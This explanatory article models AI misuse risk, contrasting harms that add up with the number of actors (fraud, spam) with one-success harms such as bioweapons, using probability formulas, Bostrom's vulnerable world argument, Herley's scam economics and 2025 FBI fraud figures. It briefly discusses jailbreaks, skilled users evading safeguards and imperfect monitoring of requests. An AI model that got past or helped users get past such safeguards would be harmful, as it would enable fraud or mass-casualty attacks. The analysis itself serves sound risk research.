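# Which AI harms grow with the number of actors, and which with the most capable one

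## What does it mean for a harm to grow with the number of actors?

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Some misuse, such as sending emails that pretend to be from a bank, does harm roughly in proportion to the number of people who engage in it. Other misuse, such as trying to build a biological weapon, does little harm until somebody succeeds, and then a single success is a catastrophe. This difference affects who should be able to use a model, how closely its developer has to monitor its users, and whether the developer can safely publish the model itself.

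Suppose ten thousand people use a chatbot to write scam messages, and each takes some money from some number of victims. If the chatbot's developer permanently bans five thousand of them, the damage falls by about half, though the exact amount depends on whether the busiest scammers were among those banned. Now suppose a group of twenty people uses the same chatbot to work on a pathogen, and the police arrest ten of them. If the group's only trained virologist is still free, the arrests may have changed nothing. If the virologist is in custody, the project is probably over. The number of people left in the group is therefore almost no guide to the remaining danger.

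The scams are an *additive harm* because the total is the sum of many separate, limited harms. The pathogen is a *one-success harm*, so large that what matters is the chance that anyone succeeds. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that where many actors have access to a powerful technology, "it only takes one individual" to cause devastation.

Harms that grow with the number of actors differ from those that need only one success in what limits the damage from a single attempt. A scammer has to persuade each victim separately and can take no more than that victim can pay, whereas a contagious disease spreads without further work from the person who released it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a long historical rise in the number of people one person could harm: perhaps five with a rock, a hundred with a bomb and 250,000 with the nuclear weapon of 1945. These figures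 are illustrative, and the last is a little misleading because it took a state, not one person, to build and deliver that weapon. Much of the argument about one-success harms is over whether AI could give a small group that sort of destructive power.

### The terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adds the condition that the user must be going against the developer's intent. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into writing a blackmail letter commits misuse under both definitions, but a government that uses its own model against its critics does so only under the first. The first definition better suits a question about the most capable actor, because that actor may well be a government or a developer. Both definitions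 leave out recklessness. A research team that publishes a biological model in the hope of curing diseases has not misused anything, though it may have made misuse easier for someone else.

An *actor* is a person, group, company or state that decides and acts as one. A fraud ring that runs four hundred chatbot accounts is one actor, even if the developer counts four hundred users.

*Uplift* is how much an AI system increases an actor's ability to cause harm, compared with the other tools available. If a poisoner could have found a recipe in a library in one afternoon, a chatbot that supplies it in a minute gives an uplift of one afternoon. People easily forget this comparison because a fluent, dangerous-looking answer is alarming even if a search engine would have found the same thing.

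A *barrier to entry* is the skill, money, time or material that an actor needs to carry out an attack. Language used to be a barrier to fraud across borders, but the 2018 forecast *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested that an attacker might soon not need to speak the target's language. The *ceiling of harm* is the worst damage that the most capable actor could do in one attack. A tool that helped a state laboratory design a disease deadlier than any in nature would raise the ceiling without increasing the number of attackers.

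The distinction between barriers and ceilings is common in writing on biology. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, used it to separate two kinds of AI. Language models, which can explain and troubleshoot, mostly bring existing capabilities to more people. Biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents, mostly extend what experts can do. Sandbrink worried most that the two together might let more people reach a higher ceiling. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, sorted the risks into the same two categories in a July 2026 brief. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) speaks of "risk from diffusion and risk from amplification", and adds that the pair fits badly with the one-size-fits-all rules governments have tended to apply to weapons of mass destruction.

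One-success harms can grow with the number of actors, as additive harms do, so they don't depend only on higher ceilings. A lower barrier lets in more scammers, each of whom adds a further loss. It also lets in more groups that want to start an epidemic, each of which adds another chance of catastrophe.

The remaining two terms describe how people get access to a model. *API access* means using the model on the developer's own servers through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software sends it requests. If the developer notices that a user keeps requesting malicious code, it can close the user's account. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. If the developer finds a dangerous capability a month after release, people who have already downloaded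 the model still have it. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, stress that nobody can undo such a release, even if severe harm begins to appear. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a forum post from July 2026, lists what a developer can do over an API (monitor, limit, refuse, revoke) and notes that the developer loses many of these options once the weights are released.

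### Four different numbers

"The number of actors" can mean at least four things: how many people have access to a capability, how many want to do harm with it, how many attempts they make, and how many attempts succeed. These numbers can differ widely. Suppose a chatbot has fifty million users, and ten thousand of them want to defraud somebody. They send thirty million messages, of which forty thousand bring in money. Suppose also that six users want to start an epidemic, and that they make one serious attempt between them, which fails.

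Access is the easiest of the four to count and the least informative. A user has an account but not the dangerous capability if the chatbot refuses every dangerous request, and some people have the capability without an account. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* names three ways terrorists or rogue states might get it: talking a model out of its safeguards (a "jailbreak"), stealing the model, or using one with open weights.

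The number of people who want to do harm depends on much besides AI, but AI may also change it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that automation can make attackers more anonymous and more psychologically distant from their victims, so some people who would otherwise hold back might go ahead. Sandbrink described a related effect in laboratory work. If AI assistants make a difficult project look achievable, more groups may try it, which raises the risk that one of them succeeds. That could happen even if the assistants were less useful than they looked.

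Attempts can multiply without any new actors. With AI, a fraudster who used to write twenty careful messages a day can send twenty thousand. The Google DeepMind paper gives the physical example of a person who can use one car as a weapon today and might one day use a fleet. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on much that no model supplies. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines for developers, notes that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with, and that existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than anything about the model does. The guidelines also recommend that developers consider the motivation, willingness, capacity and number of malicious actors, which is roughly the distinction made here.

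The total damage from an additive harm depends on the number of successful attempts and the size of each loss. The number of actors can stand in for the number of successes only if the actors are about equally active. For a one-success harm, what matters is whether any attempt succeeds. Another million users add to the danger of an epidemic only if some of them want to cause one and could conceivably do it.

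### The strength of the actor and the strength of the model

"The most capable one" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the most capable actor or the most capable model, and these need not go together. A state weapons laboratory with its own virologists may learn little from a chatbot. A beginner gets far more uplift from it but may still fail for lack of a laboratory, or of what Sandbrink calls somatic tacit knowledge, the muscle memory of handling a pipette, which written advice does little to convey.

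Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes a case in between, in which a small team, none of them top experts, wants to commit bioterrorism but keeps getting stuck. The model gives the team many hours of advice that human specialists would refuse to give. It doesn't have to be better than those specialists to do this.

People who fear different actors can favor opposite policies on the same harm. Ngo (2024) made this point about biological weapons in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. Someone who fears terrorists will want to keep dangerous models out of public hands. But military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have its AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Someone who fears states might therefore favor open release, because it helps defenders. The label "biological misuse" is thus too coarse to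 support a conclusion about access. Whether open release does more good than harm remains an empirical question, since it could help terrorists and defenders at once.

Skill also matters because capable actors are better at getting around safeguards. Rescorla (2026) says that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. If that is right, the people who get past a safeguard will tend to be more skilled than the people it stops.

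### Why a 95% success can be a failure

Suppose a developer introduces a safeguard that stops 95% of misuse. If the scammers who get past it are similar to those it blocks, and the blocked scammers don't switch to another chatbot, losses from fraud committed with the model fall by about 95%. The remaining fraud is small enough for banks and courts to keep handling.

For work on a pathogen, the same 95% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts requests, people or completed attempts, and who makes up the other 5%. A safeguard could stop everyone who had little chance of succeeding but miss the one group with a trained biologist and two years to spare. That would prevent nearly all of the misuse while barely reducing the danger. But if the 95% refers to single requests, and a weapons project needs hundreds of them, a safeguard that misses some may still detect everyone who persists.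 Redwood Research relies on this when it argues that imperfect monitoring could be enough, and it also answers the objection that if enough people try, one of them will get lucky.

The kind of harm also affects where it makes sense to intervene. Anderljung and Hazell, researchers on AI governance, divide misuse into three stages: an actor gains a capability, the misuse causes damage, and consequences follow, such as punishment for the offender and remedies for the victim. They prefer to act at the later stages where possible, since restrictions on the capability itself also affect legitimate users. With fraud there is usually time to do so, because a bank can study the first thousand cases of a new scam and block the next ten thousand. With a one-success harm, there may be no early cases to learn from and no remedy close to the scale of the damage. This is one reason Anderljung and Hazell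 find restrictions on capabilities most justified where the potential harm is especially large, other measures would not be enough alone, and developers can target the restriction narrowly. Even a blunt restriction might be reasonable against a one-success harm, though it would be absurd against spam.

### The usual sorting

People who draw this distinction commonly put spam and fraud on the additive side and biological weapons and cyberattacks on the other. Sorting by subject is a sensible place to start, but one subject can contain harms of both kinds, as cyberattacks seem to. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines list powerful cyber operations alongside chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the dangers that define the models they cover. Redwood Research treats large-scale cybercrime almost as the opposite of bioterrorism, because thousands of people already hack for a living,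 AI makes their labor cheaper, and a developer can tolerate a far larger number of harmful requests before the damage becomes unacceptable.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical case that fits neither category. Criminal groups release ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and it infects hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people each have to pay €300. Each loss is small and separate, as in fraud, but a single piece of software causes them all, so arresting half the world's other hackers would have made no difference.

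The usual sorting is therefore a hypothesis, and evidence could count against it in each field. If a few large rings took most of the money lost to fraud, fraud would depend on its most capable actors more than the sorting implies. If the danger from biology came mainly from the number of amateur groups able to attempt an attack, the number of actors would matter there too. And if many ordinary intrusions caused most of the damage from cyberattacks, much of that field would belong with fraud among the harms that grow with the number of actors.

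## How can the difference be put into mathematics?

Economists worked out much of the mathematics decades ago while studying how a community's protection depends on its members' efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the usual practice of adding up the efforts is often wrong. If an island is ringed by dikes and each family maintains one, the sea comes in at the lowest dike, so the island is only as safe as its least diligent family makes it. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. Under the best-shot rule, only the greatest effort counts, as when anyone's attempt could win a single overwhelming prize.

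Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer security and explains them with city walls. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If it depends on the wall's lowest point, the minimum counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the maximum counts.

The same rules apply to attackers. The damage from ten thousand scammers follows the sum rule. Groups trying to start an epidemic follow something closer to best shot, because one success is enough. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, studied best-shot attackers facing weakest-link defenders. They note that terrorists attacking a country need only one attack to succeed, while the intelligence agencies must stop every one. This holds even when the targets aren't physically connected because, as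 *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* points out, a single spectacular attack can make a whole counterterrorism policy look like a failure.

In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, the attackers share a prize, so each gains as much from another's success as from their own. As a result, only one attacker makes an effort while the others leave the work to that one, and the number of attackers hardly matters. The shared prize might describe the cells of a single movement, but it doesn't describe fraudsters, who keep what they steal, or unrelated groups with different aims. In general, then, the extra attackers can't be ignored.

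Adding defenders can also make a system less safe. Varian found that more people make a system more reliable when their efforts add up, but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds taking care very burdensome. The weakest-link rule partly applies to AI developers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind as acknowledging that its safety framework protects society only if all the relevant organizations offer similar protection.

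### Adding up the losses

For an additive harm, the expected damage in a year is

N × p × h

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage per success. Take the imaginary scammers who sent thirty million messages, of which forty thousand brought in money. Here p is 1 in 750. If the average victim lost $500, the total is $20 million, and halving any of the three numbers would halve it.

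N is the number of attempts, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits it into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one launches. In one example, 10 attackers make 200 attempts each per year, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. Two thousand attackers making one attempt each would do the same damage but be much harder to arrest. Anterola and colleagues add that if AI systems start running attacks by themselves at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on what the AI can do and no longer on how many attackers there are. The number of actors would then be a poor guide to the amount of harm, even for fraud.

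AI can change p and h as well as N, and the changes multiply. If a tool doubled the number of attempts, made each one 50% more likely to succeed and raised the average loss by 20%, the damage would be 3.6 times as large.

A serious limitation of the formula is that an expected value doesn't show whether damage arrives steadily or all at once. If the forty thousand scams succeed independently of one another, the yearly count will usually vary by only about two hundred either way, or half a percent, which banks can budget for. A 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster also has an expected cost of $20 million a year, but it costs nothing in most years and a hundred times the average when it happens. Anterola and colleagues met this problem when they compared their estimates with California's SB-53, which counts a billion dollars of damage from a single incident as catastrophic. Their estimates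 are yearly totals, made up mostly of attacks far below that size, so they use the billion dollars only as a rough yardstick.

### At least one success

If each of N independent attempts at a one-success harm succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that each attempt has one chance in a thousand.

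| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success | The same chance with half the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

With ten or a hundred attempts, this looks like an additive harm because halving the attempts roughly halves the danger, but with ten thousand, halving them barely reduces it. Bostrom noted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the chance that somebody acts approaches one as the number of independent actors grows.

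The number of attackers therefore matters a great deal while success is still unlikely, as we would hope it is, and stops mattering only when at least one attacker is nearly certain to succeed anyway.

This assumes that the attackers are equally capable. If they aren't, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of each attacker's chance of failing. Suppose one group of experts has a 20% chance of success and a thousand amateur groups each have a one in a hundred thousand chance. The overall chance is about 20.8%. Arresting every amateur would lower it to 20%, while arresting the experts would lower it to about 1%. But with a million amateur groups, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and the experts would hardly matter. So whether a one-success harm depends on the most capable actor or on the crowd is determined by how skill is distributed, which can't be worked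 out from the formula.

An attack usually takes several steps, all of which must work, so its chance of success, p, is the product of the chances at each step. Anterola and colleagues use such a chain for biological weapons. They observe that AI may greatly improve the steps that depend on information and still leave the whole attack unlikely, because the physical steps remain hard. This is true but can be too reassuring, because if AI makes one step nine times likelier to work, the whole attack becomes nine times likelier to succeed, however hard the other steps are. The hardest step only limits how high p can go. An increase in p from one in a million to nine in a million matters little for a single attempt but quite a lot across a hundred thousand.

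A group can also complete some steps in more than one way. It might obtain a pathogen by synthesizing it, taking it from a culture collection or isolating it from the environment. If each route had an independent 20% chance of working, a group able to try all three would have a 49% chance of obtaining the pathogen. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model with a single small probability for this step will understate the danger. Redwood Research uses the same arithmetic to argue for imperfect monitoring.

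### How long would a civilization last?

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied this reasoning to the extreme case, the end of a civilization. The aim was partly to estimate how long civilizations last, a figure used in the Drake equation to estimate how many extraterrestrial civilizations are sending out signals. Sotos observed that few people have so far been able to end ours, and that biotechnology might give thousands or millions that power.

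The model has two parameters. E is the number of entities able to end civilization, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. Civilization gets through one year with probability (1 − P)^E and through t years with probability (1 − P)^(E × t). When P is small, this is very close to e^(−E × P × t). Setting it equal to one half and solving for t gives a median survival time of about

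0.7 / (E × P) years

Suppose P, the chance that any one entity ends civilization in a given year, is one in ten million. With two such entities, say two governments with large nuclear arsenals, the median time until civilization ends is about 3.5 million years. Sotos also counted 179,765 authors with five or more papers on genetic techniques. If each of them could end civilization, the median would be about 39 years, and the chance of civilization ending in the first year would be nearly 2%. P is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from E, the number of entities.

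I wouldn't take the median of 39 years as a forecast, because the inputs are uncertain. P is a guess. If it is ten times too high, the median is 390 years, and if it is ten times too low, the median is about four. E is a proxy. Publishing five papers on genetic techniques doesn't make someone able to end civilization, and some people who could do it may have published nothing. The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in a hundred did, the median would be 3,900 years.

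Assuming independence can greatly overstate the chance that anybody succeeds. Suppose that a thousand groups all follow the same method, that there is a 10% chance the method works, and that if it does, each group has a 1% chance of carrying it out. Each group still has one chance in a thousand overall, as in the table, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance that anybody succeeds is now 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that the method doesn't work and every group fails. Attackers who relied on the same chatbot would share its mistakes in this way.

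The same reasoning applies to the whole model. If there were a 50% chance that no biological agent could end civilization, the chance of survival would never fall below 50%, however many people learned genetics. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the optimistic possibility that we are very unlikely ever to find a capability that makes our destruction nearly inevitable. Nielsen adds that this doesn't depend only on the laws of physics. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on what existing immune systems can recognize, so P can change as defenses change.

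Only the comparison remains from Sotos's result. For any fixed P, going from two entities to 179,765 shortens the median by a factor of about 90,000. That could outweigh considerable restraint by each scientist, but even the comparison assumes that scientists and governments are equally likely to use the power they have.

### The largest of many attacks

The formulas so far treat every successful attack as equally harmful, or use an average. Real attacks vary in size, and the worst one is likely to be more harmful when there are more of them.

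If F(x) is the chance that a single attack does no more than x damage, then the chance that N independent attacks all stay within that limit is F(x)^N, and the chance that the largest exceeds it is 1 − F(x)^N. This is the at-least-one formula again, with "success" now meaning an attack worse than x. More attackers therefore tend to raise the damage from the worst attack as well as the total. Varian made the related point that when defenders are drawn from a distribution, reliability depends on its order statistics, meaning the highest and lowest values in the group.

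How much the peak rises with the number of attackers depends on the shape of the distribution. If attackers' skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the peak rises slowly. The best of 100 attackers will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from 10,000 attackers to a million therefore adds about one standard deviation to the skill of the best. An AI tool that made every existing attacker one standard deviation more skilled would raise the peak by the same amount without adding any attackers.

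Damage may follow a very different curve from skill, such as a power law, in which large events are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve. With a tail exponent of 1.5, an attack a hundred times as large is a thousand times as rare. A hundredfold increase in the number of attacks then makes the largest about 22 times bigger (100 raised to the power 1/1.5). With an exponent of 3, which gives a thinner tail, the largest would be less than five times bigger. With an exponent of 1, it would be a hundred times bigger. The distribution then has no finite average, so N × p × h no longer gives a usable answer, and a few enormous attacks dominate the total however many small ones there are.

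These calculations can mislead in two ways. First, they leave out the ceiling of harm, the point where any real power law stops. No attack can destroy more than exists, and the limits of the most capable actor's abilities may set the ceiling much lower. Second, they assume that new attackers resemble the old ones. If AI brings 9,900 beginners into a field that had 100 professionals, the number of attackers grows a hundredfold, but a professional may still carry out the worst attack. Lowering the barrier to entry would then increase the total harm without making the worst attack any worse.

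### Bostrom's easy nukes

Some harms fall between a scam and a plague, in that several attempts must succeed before they add up to a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom approached such harms through a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposed instead that it took only an electric current sent through a metal object between two sheets of glass, in which case any inventive science student could have destroyed a city.

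No single student could have destroyed civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and getting them into hundreds of cities unnoticed would still be very hard. Bostrom worries that a large enough population would include hundreds of people willing to destroy one city each, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, and that they wouldn't need to coordinate. He calls the people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even if it meant great harm to themselves, the *apocalyptic residual*. One plausible guess in the paper is that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and can't be deterred, which would be over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

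So the more destructive a single incident is, the harder it can be to cause and still endanger civilization. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. If each bomb killed three million, killing that many would take 400 bombs, so bombs would have to be easy enough for 400 people to use one each. With a pathogen that killed 1.2 billion, one successful release would be enough.

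Bostrom compares two cases in which a semi-skilled team of five needs a year of work. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, though a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. If the result is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years unless policing becomes far more effective. The teams are equally skilled and numerous in both cases, but the number of successes needed to destroy civilization, K, is much lower for the pathogen. If N teams each succeed with probability p, the danger becomes acute when the expected number of successes, N × p, approaches K.

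Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to do such things, might cut the risk from these technologies by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, so the number of willing people needed for a catastrophe could be one, ten, or many thousands. Suppose the possible numbers span three to six orders of magnitude, each equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it prevents catastrophe in only 5% to 10% of cases.

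This is compatible with Sotos's model, in which halving E halves the yearly risk, because the two describe different parts of the same curve. Sotos's yearly risk is small, as in the upper rows of the table, where risk rises in proportion to the number of actors. Bostrom is considering a technology so easy to use that there would usually be far more willing users than a disaster requires, or far fewer, so halving their number would rarely change the outcome. Bostrom also thinks that screening could make a real difference if there were an early period when only specialists in certain laboratories could use the technology.

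Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more hopeful about the residual. Ćirković argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant part of it, so resisting them would make it smaller. Ćirković offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a criticism of them. By Bostrom's arithmetic, such resistance would have to shrink the residual many times over to remove most of the risk, though a much smaller reduction could be worthwhile in the early, specialist period.

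A more basic objection is that the danger may not be growing at all. In the 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson wrote that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage, with guns, germs, hacking and so on, but that nobody had produced a data series showing this for any of these harms. Hanson quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than two thousand years ago. Hanson also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of how lethal weapons are and found that, per dollar, a nuclear bomb was about level with an AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

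I think this objection is stronger against some claims than others. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by a small group had been 5%, the probability of fifty years without one would have been about 8%, so the record counts against the claim that the danger has been high for decades. But if the yearly chance had been 1%, that probability would have been 60%, so we can hardly use the record to tell that risk from no danger at all. The record also reflects the barriers of its own time. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where fire is unknown until somebody who understands the chemistry starts one that consumes everything. Until then, the inhabitants' records would have been perfectly reassuring. Still, an imaginary planet isn't evidence about ours, and Hanson is right that people who assert a trend should have to demonstrate it. Bostrom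 also leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this sense.

### Three kinds of harm

Besides the usual two kinds of harm, additive and one-success, the mathematics supports a third, harms *limited by the ceiling*. In these, the worst outcome depends on how much the most capable actor can do, and weaker actors' attempts barely affect it.

People often confuse harms that depend on the most capable actor with one-success harms, because a single attack can be decisive in both. Suppose that a state laboratory could make a weapon that would kill a hundred million people, that the next most capable group could kill ten thousand, and that five thousand amateurs could kill five each. Doubling the number of amateurs adds 25,000 possible deaths but leaves the worst case unchanged. Closing the laboratory reduces the worst case by a factor of ten thousand. An AI model that helped only beginners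 would not change the worst case, while one that helped only the laboratory's experts might double it without adding any attackers.

Now suppose the laboratory's method leaks and three hundred other groups can attempt it, each with a 1% chance of success. The worst case is still a hundred million deaths, but the chance that at least one group causes it is 95%, and arresting any one group barely changes that chance. The weapon is the same, but the harm, which was limited by the ceiling, has become a one-success harm.

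## Which harms are the sum of many small ones, and what limits them?

The usual examples of additive harm are spam, fraud, impersonation, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and influence campaigns. Each consists of separate harms to separate people. A tool that makes each attempt take almost no money or effort may multiply the total harm, depending on what limited it before.

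In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, studied this question for crimes committed for money. Most people neglect most precautions and come to no harm, even though security engineers traditionally assume that each user faces an attacker who keeps trying until something works, and so has to block every possible attack. One reason is that users far outnumber attackers. The internet had about two billion users when Herley wrote, so even two million criminals would have had a thousand users each, and hardly anyone could have had an attacker's full attention. The other reason is that criminals have to make a profit, and many technically feasible attacks lose money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs, which might open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's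 dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Herley calls an attack *scalable* if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Sending a scam email to two million people costs hardly more than sending it to one million. The cost of a *non-scalable* attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, because each target takes some work. For example, an attacker who gets past a security question by looking up where a victim went to school has to start again with the next victim. People mostly see scalable attacks, but most types of attack are non-scalable, because any work on individual targets makes an attack non-scalable.

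Some scams have a scalable first stage and a non-scalable second one. The "Nigerian prince" email goes out to millions, but somebody then has to correspond with everyone who replies. AI has its largest effect on this second stage, where human labor limits the scam's scale. Suppose a scam costs $10,000 to set up and each correspondence takes $5 of a person's time. A thousand correspondences cost $15,000 in total, and a million cost about $5 million. If a chatbot can conduct each one for a cent, a thousand cost $10,010 and a million cost $20,000.

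The attacker still has to satisfy what Herley treats as the basic condition of the business, that the average gain from an attack exceeds its cost:

E(G) − C > 0

Here E(G) is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Herley argues that C is never quite zero, because if it were, spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

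### Finding one victim in ten thousand

For non-scalable attacks, the hard part is often choosing whom to attack. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is *viable*, meaning that they would fall for a scam and the scammer could make money from them. Each attempt costs $50 and each success brings in $1,000, so 1 attempt in 20 must succeed for the scammer to break even. Attacking people at random would cost $500,000 for every $1,000 gained. The scammer therefore needs signs that someone is viable, such as their occupation or postcode.

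If d is the proportion of people who are viable, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that somebody who shows the sign is viable. When d is small and the sign is far from conclusive, that chance is approximately

d × P(sign | viable) / P(sign | not viable)

This must be at least T, the success rate the scammer needs, so the sign must be at least T/d times as common among viable people as among others. If T is 1 in 20 and d is 1 in 10,000, the sign must be at least 500 times as common.

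Few signs are nearly that good. For comparison, Herley cites medical tests that doctors have had decades to improve. A mammogram is positive for about 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of women without it, a ratio of about 14. The ratio for diagnosing appendicitis is about 8. Scammers also have less to learn from than doctors, because they need many victims to find out what victims have in common.

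If AI makes each attempt 100 times cheaper, at 50 cents, only 1 attempt in 2,000 has to succeed to cover the cost. The sign then needs to be only 5 times as common among viable people as among everyone else, so one as informative as either medical test would be more than enough. At 10 cents an attempt, 1 success in 10,000 covers the cost, and the scammer can stop choosing victims.

Lower costs can also increase harm without any new criminals, by exposing people who used to be safe because they were hard to pick out. A scammer who needs a very high success rate can attack only the most obvious targets. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer has to look for a sign that is 10,000 times as common among viable targets as among other people, and so reaches fewer than 1% of the viable targets. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explains that attacks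 requiring individual effort are profitable only against people of unusually high and visible value, and that most users never experience most attacks. A skilled con artist may not find it worthwhile to spend a week on a retired teacher with modest savings, but could easily find it worthwhile to have a chatbot do it.

The hundredfold saving has to apply to the whole cost, though. If $20 of the original $50 paid for work that AI can't do, the cost can't fall below $20, and the sign must still be 200 times as common among viable people.

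### What cheap text doesn't buy

The work that AI can't do often comes after the deception has succeeded. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves rely on "money mules", who receive a transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Many mules don't know what they are taking part in, and each is useful only once or twice before transactions start to bounce. According to Herley, the supply of mules limits password theft much more than the supply of passwords does, which is why criminals sell stolen bank credentials for a tiny fraction of the account balances.

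Suppose a gang has enough money mules for 50 thefts a month and used to trick 60 people a month into revealing their passwords. With AI it tricks 6,000, but it can still empty only 50 accounts. It will choose the richest 50, so its income will rise, but probably by much less than a hundredfold. The total harm is the sum of the victims' losses, but the gang's scarcest input determines how many thefts it can commit, as in Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule.

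This limit is probably weaker than it was. A scammer who persuades a victim to send cryptocurrency needs no mule, because no bank can reverse the payment. Herley thought there was less money in cybercrime than people assumed, and cited estimates of $97 million in worldwide revenue from fake antivirus software and $10 million from emails pretending to be from a friend stranded abroad without money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists $8.6 billion in losses to investment scams for 2025. These are different scams, and victims' losses aren't the same as criminals' revenue, but Herley's conclusion that the pool of money is small looks out of date.

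Scammers also compete for victims. Herley points out that if one person in a million falls for the Nigerian prince scam, two billion users include 2,000 victims. A second gang that emails everyone reaches the same 2,000 people. If these victims have a limited amount of money to lose, ten gangs may do little more damage than one, and arresting five of the ten may just leave more money for the other five.

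The number of scammers matters less when they compete for the same victims. When a person has to write to each victim, there are more potential victims than scammers can handle, so each additional scammer adds roughly as much harm as the one before. Once chatbots do the writing, one gang might be able to correspond with everyone who would believe the scam. AI would then increase the total harm while making it depend less on how many people commit fraud.

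Mass attacks are also easy to notice. A message that reaches millions of people alerts both defenders and rival criminals. AI may weaken this limit too, since a chatbot can word every message differently to get past filters that look for copies. But the messages still have to lead to a website or a payment account, and a scammer who sets up a new one for each victim again pays for each target.

### What the fraud figures count

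IC3's annual report for 2025 was its first to include a section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), IC3 received 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, out of more than a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists some of the methods the FBI described, including fake social media profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

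| Losses reported for 2025 | Total | Related to AI | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| All other internet crime | $12.3 billion | $261 million | 2.1% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams could explain much of the difference, because they tend to be large and account for 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. The averages therefore don't establish that AI doubles what a scammer can take.

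The 4.3% is also a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI. The FBI thinks its count may be too low, iTnews reports. It counts complaints that refer to AI, and a victim who never realized that the voice on the phone was a clone has no reason to mention AI. The count may therefore miss the most convincing fakes. It could also include some fraud that didn't involve AI, because some victims will blame AI by mistake.

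Even a perfect count of scams involving AI wouldn't measure how much AI helped the scammers. A romance scammer who used AI to generate a profile picture might have done as well with a stolen photograph.

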